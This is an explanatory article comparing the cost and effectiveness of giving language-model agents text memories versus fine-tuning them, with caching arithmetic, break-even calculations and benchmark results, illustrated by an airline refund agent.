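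Writing instructions for an agent can cost little. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), the most expensive run of automatic prompt optimisation cost under $10. Using the improved prompt costs more, because the model processes it on every call and an agent may make dozens of calls for one task.

In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in coding agents. They gave the agents a package of relevant code, up to about 14,000 tokens, so the agents wouldn't have to search for it. The agents issued 18 to 34 per cent fewer reading and searching commands, but in the main experiments each run cost 33 to 42 per cent more, with no measurable improvement in the share of bugs fixed. A much shorter package of about 1,200 tokens changed the cost by between −12 and +5 per cent. The packages contained code rather than past experience, but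 a stored lesson adds to the cost of a run in the same way.

Using past experience can cost more than it saves, even when the experience is relevant. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), a coding agent with no past experience cost $0.79 per task. Giving it the right earlier experience lowered the cost to $0.77, but letting it search for experience itself raised the cost to $0.98.

Memory can also shorten a model's output, which matters because output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. In Hassell and colleagues' classification tests, stored critiques cut reasoning models' thinking text by 32 per cent on average. If a model normally thinks for 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, that saves about 0.6 cents per answer.

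External memory can slow an agent down or speed it up, depending on what it replaces. Searching a store adds a step before the model can answer, and Du describes systems that first decide whether a search is needed. But retrieval can be faster than rereading a long history. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit cite a test in which Mem0 cut the 95th-percentile response time (the time that only the slowest 5 per cent of answers exceed) by 91 per cent.

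The memory store also needs maintenance, which includes merging duplicates, settling contradictions and deleting old rules. ACE does this through small edits, which cut adaptation time by 86.9 per cent on average compared with earlier methods. Rewriting all the notes at once can reduce accuracy. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe in their ACE paper, a model rewriting its notes cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent reached with no notes.

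### How caching changes the bill

When several prompts begin with the same text, a provider can store the results of processing that text and reuse them. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model needed 29,350 billion operations per question with eight worked examples in the prompt. When the results for the examples were stored and reused, it needed 3,340 billion, only 5 per cent more than with no examples. However, the stored results took up 216 MB instead of 25 MB.

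Providers pass on much of the saving. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached reads at a tenth of the normal input price for most models, a twentieth for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. With Sonnet 5.5, an 8,000-token playbook costs 1.6 cents per call at the normal price and 0.08 cents from the cache. Storing the text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour.

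Caching therefore favours a stable playbook that every customer's conversation can share. A case bank selects different records for each customer, so the system usually has to process them afresh at the start of each conversation. Edits are expensive too, because changing one entry invalidates the cache for everything after it. Yang and colleagues give the condition under which deleting old text saves money:

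R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

B is the number of tokens deleted, S the number that follow them, R the number of calls still to come, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. If a 1,000-token record has 5,000 tokens after it and c is 0.1, deleting it saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens on each later call but immediately costs the equivalent of 4,500. Deleting it saves money overall only if the agent will make more than 45 further calls. An airline can avoid much of this expense by revising the playbook between batches of conversations.

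The same discount weakens the financial case for replacing a full history with extracted facts. Without caching, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's memory system would become cheaper than the full history at the second question, but with caching it took about ten questions. Their calculation applies the discount to every later question, which suits a customer who asks ten questions in a row. If the customer returned the next day, a one-hour cache would have expired, and the memory system would become cheaper sooner.

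### The break-even point

Suppose a fine-tuned model and a model with a memory do the job equally well. If training costs F, and each query costs m with the memory and f with the fine-tuned model, their total costs after N queries are N × m and F + N × f. These are equal when

N = F / (m − f)

The break-even point is thus the one-off training cost divided by the saving per query. (Any one-off cost of building the memory should come off F.)

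Suppose that training costs $2,000 and removes the need for 8,000 tokens of stored text per query. At $0.50 per million tokens, that saves $0.004 per query, so training pays for itself after 2,000 / 0.004 = 500,000 queries. If the airline has to retrain every 100,000 queries, training costs $0.02 per query to save $0.004, and it never breaks even.

A query here is one call to the model. If each conversation takes ten calls, caching at Anthropic's usual rates changes the result as follows:

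| How the airline pays for the 8,000 tokens | Cost per conversation | Conversations needed to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full price on every call | $0.040 | 50,000 |
| Stored on the first call, cached for the other nine | $0.0086 | About 233,000 |
| Cached on all ten calls | $0.004 | 500,000 |

The middle row resembles a case bank, and the last row resembles a shared playbook in constant use. As input prices fall, training also takes more queries to break even. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives an input price of $8 per million tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. A 20 per cent cut in the saving per query raises the break-even number of queries by 25 per cent.

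### Eighteen dollars against ten thousand

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares the cost of writing lessons with the cost of RL training. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model, wrote the lessons by working through 100 mathematics problems three times, with five attempts at each problem. This took six hours and cost about $18. Repeating ReTool's RL training on a 32-billion-parameter model took the team about 20,000 GPU hours, which comes to $10,000 at their assumed rate of $0.50 an hour, or $40,000 at $2 an hour.

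The two sums bought very different improvements. These are average scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, in per cent, with a code tool available throughout:

| Model and method | Learning cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, written lessons | $4 | 29.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, written lessons | $3 | 13.5 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, written lessons | $18 | 80.0 | 82.7 |

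DeepSeek scored higher than the trained model even without lessons. The two 32-billion-parameter models started from almost the same score, and RL added 37.4 points to one while the lessons added 4.4 to the other. The lessons cost far less per point, but the paper does not show that spending more on them would have closed the gap. The $18 did make a difference, because when DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without first attempting the problems, it scored 79.8, no better than with no lessons.

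The trained model is cheaper to use, however. Each problem costs about $0.02 with DeepSeek and its lessons, and $0.005 with the trained model on four busy GPUs. By the break-even formula, RL recovers its extra cost after about 665,000 problems. At 400 problems an hour on the four GPUs, that would take 69 days running continuously.

Those GPUs cost $48 a day whether or not anyone uses them, enough to pay for 2,400 problems with DeepSeek. The frozen model is more accurate, and below that daily volume it is also cheaper, even if training is free. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* is therefore right that its approach suits services with little or irregular traffic. RL could still be worth the money for a busy service that needs a small model.

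### When each approach is cheaper

Fine-tuning can save more computation by letting a small model replace a large one than by shortening the prompt. *MELABenchv1* (2025), which tests models on the Maltese language, found that small fine-tuned models needed orders of magnitude less computation per answer than large prompted ones, so the computation used to train them mattered less as the number of answers grew.

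Suppose a refund conversation uses 30,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At full price, it costs 8 cents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 0.7 cents with Qwen3-8B at Thinking Machines' rates. The savings would cover the $2,000 of training after about 27,000 conversations, if the small model handles refunds equally well. Caching would narrow this price gap, and a dedicated server for the small model would raise the airline's fixed costs.

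An airline whose refund rules change every month would need more than 27,000 conversations a month to justify retraining the small model each time. If retraining only removed a shared, cached playbook from the prompt, the airline would need more than 500,000. With less traffic, or if the airline can't train the base model, editing the playbook is cheaper. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper when the work is steady, the rules seldom change, and the trained model stays in use long enough to recover its training cost.

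## Can training and memory be combined?

An airline doesn't have to choose between retraining its refund agent and giving it a memory. It can keep the refund rules in notes and train the agent to use them. It can let the agent make small, temporary changes to its own weights while it works. Or it can collect lessons as text and train them into the weights later. (MemSFT, sparse memory fine-tuning and Memento's trained retriever also mix the approaches, but they put what they learn in separate components.)

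### Training an agent to use its notes

Notes help an agent only if it reads the right ones. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes training agents to use notes about three large workspaces: an invented law firm with about 100 million tokens of documents, an invented office-supplies company's data warehouse, and Engram's own internal records. Engram has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an agent service for workspaces like these and trains models on its customers' information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

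Engram used GRPO with LoRA to train an agent that read notes but did not write them. A separate agent built on Claude models had written the notes, and the trained agent read them using a prompt that GEPA had optimised. The training rewarded accurate answers and penalised cost, while the notes, documents and prompt stayed fixed. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose by 7 to 20 points compared with the same agent using the same notes and prompt without this training, so the gain came from the training.

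In one example, a new engineer asks an agent which setup instructions to follow. The notes record that a newer document has replaced an older one, so the agent opens the newer document to check the details. Training can strengthen this habit of checking the current document without storing the instructions themselves in the weights. The refund agent could likewise learn to look up the current cancellation limit instead of remembering it.

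An agent trained on fixed notes can also earn its reward by memorising their contents. If the notes give a limit of 24 hours throughout training, the agent may keep applying that limit after the airline edits them. In Engram, a model trained once on the original notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies rather than the notes' contents. This is good evidence against severe over-specialisation, but an edit can reveal a memorised answer only if it changes the correct answer.

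Training cost about 5 to 30 per cent as much as building the notes. Engram estimates that the savings will cover the cost of training within days, because the trained models cost less per query than frontier models of similar accuracy, though the time depends on how many queries a customer runs. All the reported gains are on tasks inside the three workspaces. None of the post's listed sections covers general abilities outside them, such as knowledge, instruction-following or safety.

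Combining training with a text memory may do less damage to general ability than RL alone. When an agent's prompt is fixed and uninformative, RL has to put everything specific to the task into the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between updating text, which absorbs task-specific lessons, and updating the weights more slowly through RL. On reasoning tasks, its models diverged up to 70 per cent less from the base model (measured by KL divergence) than models trained with RL alone. They also forgot less, reached higher scores and adapted better to a second task.

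### Training an agent to keep its own notes

Engram's trained agent never writes memory entries. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OPD-Evolver*, trained agents to write them, as well as to select past experience, act on it and manage the store. The store holds full records of attempts, short tips, reusable procedures, and templates for commands or code. For each task, a search returns candidates and the agent chooses which to read. Every 30 tasks, the agent reviews the store and can merge or delete entries.

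Training needs to know which entries helped. The system compares tasks where the agent used an entry with tasks where the search found the same entry but the agent left it out:

value = Σ ρ × (average reward when used − average reward when left out)

The sum is over groups of similar tasks, and ρ is the share of times the agent uses the entry after a search finds it. Suppose searches find a lesson about checking booking dates in 20 refund cases. The agent uses the lesson in ten cases and succeeds in eight of them, but succeeds in only five of the ten where it doesn't use the lesson. The success rates differ by 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, so the lesson's value is 0.15. A further adjustment gives less weight to entries the agent has seldom used. The estimate can mislead if the agent tends to use the lesson in easier cases.

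The system then trains the agent on these values through self-distillation. The method resembles SDFT, but the teacher is given hindsight, such as the values of the entries or a successful attempt at a similar task, instead of a demonstration.

The training tasks came from different sources than the test benchmarks, and every agent began testing with an empty memory. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average score across ten tests was 41.3 per cent without memory, 43.2 with ReasoningBank, 45.8 with the best rival memory system and 49.7 with OPD-Evolver. The skill of using memory therefore carried over to unfamiliar tasks, the opposite of over-specialisation.

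Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B separate the effects of memory and training on three kinds of interactive coding task:

| Version of the agent | Shell commands | Security puzzles | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no training | 30.4 | 26.0 | 38.9 |
| Memory, no training | 32.1 | 28.0 | 39.2 |
| Memory and training | 36.2 | 34.0 | 45.9 |

Memory alone added 1.4 points on average. Training alone, with the memory store removed at test time, added about 3 to 4. The two together added 6.9, more than the sum of the separate gains. The trained agents also wrote more specific lessons. After a failed attempt to reach the stairs in a maze game, the untrained model wrote that it should verify its goal, while the trained one wrote that exploring only the adjacent squares was not enough.

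The advantage over ordinary training is less clear. On the same coding benchmark with the 9-billion-parameter model, OPD-Evolver beat GRPO by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on agent tasks and on questions about agents' histories, so the effect on general knowledge, instruction-following and safety is unknown.

### Weights that last for one task

Another way to limit damage is to discard the new weights after each use. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*. They treat a request as difficult if the model's two most likely actions have similar probabilities. For each difficult request, the model writes one similar practice example, trains a LoRA on it, answers the request and then restores the original weights. Accuracy on four tool-use benchmarks rose by an average of 5.5 points. Restoring the weights prevents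 forgetting from building up across requests, but it also erases what the model learned.

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* presents TMEM, which keeps its weight changes for a whole episode, such as one long search or a set of questions about a long conversation history. When the context reaches a set length, the agent writes questions and answers about its contents. The system briefly trains a LoRA on these with supervised learning. The LoRA modifies the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the model's last four blocks. The system then clears the context and the agent continues. Each later round of training adds to the same LoRA, which starts again from zero in the next episode.

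All results in the comparison below use Qwen3-8B. The first three columns measure overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones. The last column shows accuracy on the benchmark for learning from context that is also called CL-Bench.

| Memory | LoCoMo (conversations) | LongMemEval (conversations) | Eight-question searches | CL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 3.5 | 17.9 | 32.2 |
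| Summary | 24.3 | 31.7 | 22.9 | 32.2 |
| Retrieval | 20.9 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 28.7 |
| TMEM | 26.8 | 41.9 | 25.1 | 33.9 |

TMEM's lead is large on LongMemEval and small elsewhere. On CL-Bench it is five of 289 tasks, and the 289 were limited to tasks that another model had answered at least partly correctly. The form of the training text made a large difference. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the LongMemEval score was 41.2 after training on questions and answers, but 10.4 after training on the raw conversation. With that model, TMEM took 6.6 seconds per LongMemEval episode, compared with 5.1 for summaries and 15.3 for retrieval, but needed nearly twice as much GPU memory as either.

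The LoRA could still do harm before it is reset. To learn quickly, TMEM confines its updates to the input directions that the original weights amplify most. OPLoRA avoids the dominant directions of the original weights to protect old abilities, so TMEM may be learning faster at greater risk to those abilities. TMEM's main experiments measure memory, search and learning from context, and do not test what else changes during an episode.

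In an optional further stage, the researchers train the base model with RL to write better questions and answers. This raised the LongMemEval score by another 4.9 points, but the reset does not undo these changes to the weights.

### A memory that outlives its model

A returning customer would have to start again with TMEM. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, carry a memory from one session to the next without training the base model. A trained encoder turns each session into a block of numbers of fixed size. A small network called a gate merges this block with the existing memory, and a decoder turns the result into a LoRA. The gate's update is

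new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × new session

where z lies between 0 and 1 and differs for each number in the block. If z were always 0.9 for one number, a session's contribution to it would shrink to 35 per cent of its original size after ten more sessions. The memory never grows, so it has to let some information fade. The gate learns from examples of the intended application what to keep.

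The methods differ in how long their changes last:

| Method | What is discarded | What persists |
|---|---|---|
| Acikgoz and colleagues | The LoRA, after each request | Nothing |
| TMEM | The LoRA, after each episode | Any earlier RL training of the base model |
| RPMem | Details that the gate lets fade | The merged memory, from which the decoder makes a new LoRA |

A developer can keep RPMem's memory, the accumulated block of numbers, when changing the base model by training a new decoder for the new model. An ordinary LoRA usually has to be converted or retrained.

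On PERMA, which tests whether an assistant keeps up with a user's changing preferences, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5 per cent with RPMem, 72.5 with the full history in its context and 60.4 after supervised fine-tuning. On another benchmark, a text memory called LightMem beat RPMem by 81.3 to 69.8 when the relevant preference was ten turns old, but RPMem led by 74.8 to 73.5 after 300 turns. RPMem's gate had trained on part of each benchmark and the text memories had not, so some of RPMem's lead may come from that training.

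All three of RPMem's benchmarks concern what a user has told the assistant, so they don't measure whether the LoRA makes the model worse at arithmetic or less careful with tools. RPMem also gives up some of the main benefits of text. An employee can't read the block of numbers to find a mistaken preference, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that text is still valuable when an answer needs precise evidence and a source.

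### Moving lessons from text into weights

A lesson stored as text is easy to correct while it is new. Once it has settled, training it into the weights means the model no longer has to reread it. But training on experience doesn't ensure that a model learns from it. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) tested this on 749 software tasks. The model solved 5.3 per cent unaided and 76.4 per cent with relevant experience in its context. Ordinary supervised training on the recorded attempts raised the unaided score only to 8.0 per cent. Distillation, which trains the model to behave without the experience in its context as it does with it, raised the score to 51.4 per cent, or 65 per cent of the gain from having the experience in context. On six text games, distillation kept 93 per cent of that gain and ordinary training kept none.

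Deleting the text right after training would therefore be a mistake. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a university project unrelated to the company, tests each skill before removing its records from the searchable store. It compares the trained model without the records against the base model with them, using cases reserved for this test. The records can be removed if the trained model does about as well or better and also passes a minimum score.

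Suppose the refund agent's trained version handles 46 of 50 reserved cases correctly without records, and its base version handles 45 with them. The airline could then retire those records. If the scores were instead 24 and 20, training would have helped, but the agent would still fail more than half the cases and should keep its records.

In the main test of this rule, the trained model answered questions that require facts from several documents, with 600 records in the store. Three of five skills passed. The table compares ways of pruning the store, with the same trained model in every row:

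| What happens to the records | Records still searchable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove nearly all after training | 13 | 66.8 |
| Remove some at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove those of skills that pass | 269 | 70.9 |

Testing before removal avoided nearly all of the loss. However, 584 of the 600 records came from the benchmark's official training answers, so little of the store could have come from an agent's own work. The rule also checks only whether the weights have absorbed a lesson, not whether it will stay true. A refund limit that passes the test in March may change in April, and restoring the archived record would not remove the old limit from the weights.

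In a separate comparison on ALFWorld's household tasks, the agent succeeded 82.1 per cent of the time with records and frozen weights, 85.1 per cent with trained weights and no records, and 90.3 per cent with the full method. Yang and colleagues tested only task benchmarks, and they warn that passing the check does not establish safety.

When lessons are moved into weights, new ones can again overwrite old ones. *PEAM* (2026) trained a Minecraft agent on crafting, then gathering, then combat. The agent lost 78.5 per cent of its early crafting performance with full fine-tuning, 43.3 per cent with a penalty on changes to important weights (EWC), and 32.4 per cent with a single shared LoRA. With a separate LoRA for each category, there was no measurable loss. Separate LoRAs work only if the system can tell which category a task belongs to, and they protect the learned categories from each other,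 not the model's other abilities.

### What happens to general ability

The best evidence on general ability comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, who measured both sides of the exchange. They summarised an agent's experience as text, then used distillation to train its effect into the feed-forward layers. Two ratios describe the result:

gain transferred = (trained model without text − base model without text) / (base model with text − base model without text)

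ability retained = trained model's score on other tests / base model's score on them

For agents, the other tests covered general knowledge, short factual questions and mathematics. The method also added general questions, paired with the model's own answers, to the training data, which is a form of replay. Zhang and colleagues compared low-rank changes to existing weights, as in LoRA, with new channels added beside those weights.

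| Model and task | Type of update | Gain transferred | Ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, household tasks | Both | 128–133% | About 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, household tasks | New channels | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, household tasks | Low-rank | 101% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, customer service | Low-rank | −92% | 98.5% |

The two GPT-OSS-20B models had learned the household tasks almost equally well, but one had lost most of its general ability, which tests on those tasks alone would not have shown. On τ²-bench's customer service tasks, the low-rank model kept its general ability, but its success rate fell from 60.3 per cent before training to 56.3 per cent. New channels raised success to 62.0 per cent, still below the 64.7 per cent that the base model reached with the text. These are small differences on 100 test cases, but they give little support for moving a refund agent's lessons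 into its weights.

Losses were much smaller when the lessons were single facts. After 50 factual updates in sequence, a 14-billion-parameter model with new channels kept 88.9 per cent of the gain and 99.8 per cent of its other performance. The updates did not include the longer chains of behaviour that an agent's experience involves.

Combining training with memory can reduce the loss of general ability but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Cortex* and *Learning, Fast and Slow* provide evidence that general ability is retained under some conditions. For Engram's agents, OPD-Evolver, TMEM and RPMem, the reported gains in memory and task performance are little evidence of how training affected other abilities.

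Adding notes to a model's context can also lower its general scores. With the household experience in its context and its weights unchanged, Qwen2.5 retained only 86 per cent of its general performance, slightly less than after training. An airline that combines training with notes should therefore run its general tests on both the old and the new weights, each with and without the notes. If scores fall only when the notes are attached, the airline can shorten the notes or retrieve them more selectively. If scores fall with the new weights and no notes, editing the notes won't restore them.
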